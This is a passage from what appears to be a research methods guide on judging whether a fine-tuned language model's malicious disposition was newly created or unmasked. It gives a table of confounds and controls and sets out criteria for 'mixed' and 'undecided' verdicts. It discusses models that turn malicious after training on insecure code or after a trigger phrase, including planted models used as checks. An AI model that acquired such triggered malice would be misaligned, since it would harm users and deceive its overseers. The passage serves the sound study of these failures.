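| A scoring cut-off or widely spaced doses | A smooth rise looks like a jump. | Continuous scores, closely spaced doses and a separate curve for each seed |
| A behaviour that is simple to learn | First acquisition looks fast. | Unfamiliar behaviours of similar complexity |
| Too many trainable parameters | A real head start disappears. | The same test with smaller shares of the parameters |
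| Extra restraint in the control model | The other model seems to have a head start. | An unmodified model as a second control |
| Text left in the context or in saved notes | The shift seems to persist after withdrawal. | Removing each store separately, and all of them together |
| Good and bad answers of different length | Reversal looks fast, or re-exposure seems to fail. | Matched answers |
| A high learning rate | Reversal looks fast. | Unrelated training that changes the weights by the same amount |
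| Tests without the relevant cue | Recovery looks complete. | Prompts that resemble the bad data |
| Damage to the model | The behaviour seems to have gone. | Tests of general ability and coherence |
| An incomplete correction | Relearning looks fast. | Matching on log-probability margins |
| A general effect of later fine-tuning | The behaviour seems to relapse. | The same fine-tuning on the original model |

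### When to answer "mixed" or "undecided"

Calling a disposition "mixed" means that part of it is old and part is new, which needs evidence for both parts. A 50% probability that the disposition is new does not establish this. Suppose blocking a structure already present in the original weights stops a model from becoming malicious, but the malice appears only after a phrase that was meaningless to the model before training. Then the malicious character would be old, but its link to the phrase would be new. Costa and Vicente's results would also support a verdict of "mixed" if further runs confirmed that training on insecure code both brings out a darker character and weakens the boundaries between characters.

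"Undecided" describes the evidence, and it is the right verdict when the same procedure gives the wrong answer on a planted model, when a control reproduces the supposed signature, or when the conclusion changes with assumptions the experimenter cannot check. For example, if the plan required 80% for a verdict of "unmasked", the illustrative case would pass at 85% if the results were treated as independent, but fail at 75% if only first acquisition were counted.

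Even if the tests don't settle whether a disposition was created or unmasked, a developer can retrain the saved copy on better data, then fine-tune the retrained model on several other narrow datasets. If the same character appears again, the problem probably began earlier in training.
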